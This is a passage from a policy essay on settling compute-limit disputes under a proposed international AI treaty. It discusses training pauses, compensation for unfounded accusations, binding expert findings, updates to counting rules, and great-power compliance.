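If B keeps training from day 2 to day 45, its chips perform another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the treaty allows for a whole run. The tribunal could order B to delete the resulting model, but B would keep what it had learned from the model. If the model was dangerous, it might also have done harm by then.

A pause harms B even if B is innocent. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for 43 days wastes about 10 million chip-hours, or $21 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. B can avoid most of this loss by using the chips to serve customers with older models. The delay may matter more than the money. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and 43 days is about a fifth of that lead.

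A rival would therefore be tempted to make accusations just to slow B down. MIRI's drafts allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, and their articles on inspections and disputes set no penalty for an unfounded accusation. Under the chemical weapons ban, the council must consider whether a government that abused its right to request an inspection should pay some of the costs.

A reasonable compromise would be to pause only the disputed model, and only if A's evidence is good enough to need an answer. The pause would end after 30 days unless the tribunal renewed it, much as MIRI's emergency changes to compute limits lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. B could not train the model further or release it, but could do other declared work. MIRI's drafts go much further by requiring a facility to switch off its chips if the secretariat cannot verify what they are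 doing. Drafters should probably reserve that shutdown for a state that refuses access, since it would also cut off ordinary customers.

If the charge fails, someone should compensate B. English courts usually require a party seeking an interim order to promise to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Applying this rule strictly to a treaty would discourage honest accusations, especially from poorer countries. All the parties could instead pay into a fund that covers B's direct losses when A made a reasonable mistake, and A could repay the fund if it had been reckless or dishonest.

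### Should the finding bind, and should dissents be public?

Arms control treaties rarely give anyone the power to impose a resolution to a dispute. FAS's *Article VI*, an analysis of the treaty banning all nuclear tests, notes that neither the treaty's council nor its conference can do so. Governments may sign more readily, and experts may speak more freely, if findings are only advisory.

But if the count were only advisory, the loser could reopen the argument before the council, where its allies can vote for whichever number they prefer. The count and the tribunal's reading of the treaty should therefore bind A and B, though the council could still choose the response. Only findings about a vaguely worded capability should remain advisory.

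All parties should see the dissents and the replies to them, and the public should see a version with secrets removed. Signed dissents would make experts more accountable but expose them to pressure from their own governments. WTO panels keep members' individual opinions anonymous, and an AI treaty could do the same for its experts.

### Who changes the counting rules?

The If Anyone Builds It draft allows quick changes to technical definitions. The secretariat proposes a change, and if the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority decides. In the two-country version, either government can veto the change. Miotti proposes that the parties review the limit at least once a year and leave adjustments to the future agency. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

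Quick rule changes help when developers find a training method that the old rules miss, but they are risky if a majority can rewrite a definition to target a state it dislikes. A veto prevents that, but it also lets a state protect a loophole it is using. The drafts don't specify whether an emergency change to a compute limit applies to runs already under way, so B could start a legal run that becomes illegal two weeks later.

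The parties should decide on the limit, because it reflects how much risk they accept, but a technical panel could update the counting method. Each update would take effect unless a large majority of the council objected. Either kind of change should normally apply only to runs that start afterwards, and a new method should not be grounds for reopening an old case. If a run already under way turned out to be dangerous, the secretariat could pause it without declaring B in breach.

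### Would a great power accept an unwelcome finding?

Sceptics can point to a poor record. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that governments had made relatively few attempts to bring weapons disputes to the International Court of Justice. Great powers have also refused to accept rulings in other disputes. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part and declared the ruling void.

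The politics of AI look no easier. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the US and Chinese governments see each other as the problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced their AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while the US at first issued no matching statement. Finke expects that, unless the parties can switch off each other's AI infrastructure, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also thinks governments may see an expert council as a limit on their sovereignty, because it might weigh AI's risks differently than they do.

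That last objection is much weaker when experts are counting operations. Finke's council would advise on when AI development is safe enough to resume, which depends on values as well as facts. An expert who adds up B's operations doesn't have to make value judgments, such as how to weigh unemployment against extinction.

The point about reputation also partly favours an expert body. B's reputation suffers only if other governments believe the charge, and most of them cannot check A's satellite pictures. Some of those governments have leverage over chip supplies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would find it easier to restrict supplies to a state that a neutral expert had found in breach than to one that only its rival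 had accused.

A finding can also narrow the dispute even if B rejects it. A first claimed 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and B claimed 7.8 × 10²⁴. After the joint count, they disagree only about a 4% excess and the meaning of two words. A would find it hard to justify an airstrike on those grounds. If the count shows that B complied, A's allies have a good reason not to join in sanctions.

This does not require the United States and China to trust each other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, suggest in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

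The South China Sea ruling supports both sides of this argument. In 2020 the United States adopted the tribunal's main conclusions as its official position, so the ruling did give other governments a shared position to support. But the United States was already China's rival, and China still occupies the reefs. An expert finding would probably help most if B had made a mistake or read the treaty differently. If B had decided that a forbidden model was worth more than its reputation and its chip supply, the finding would mainly serve as a warning to everyone else.
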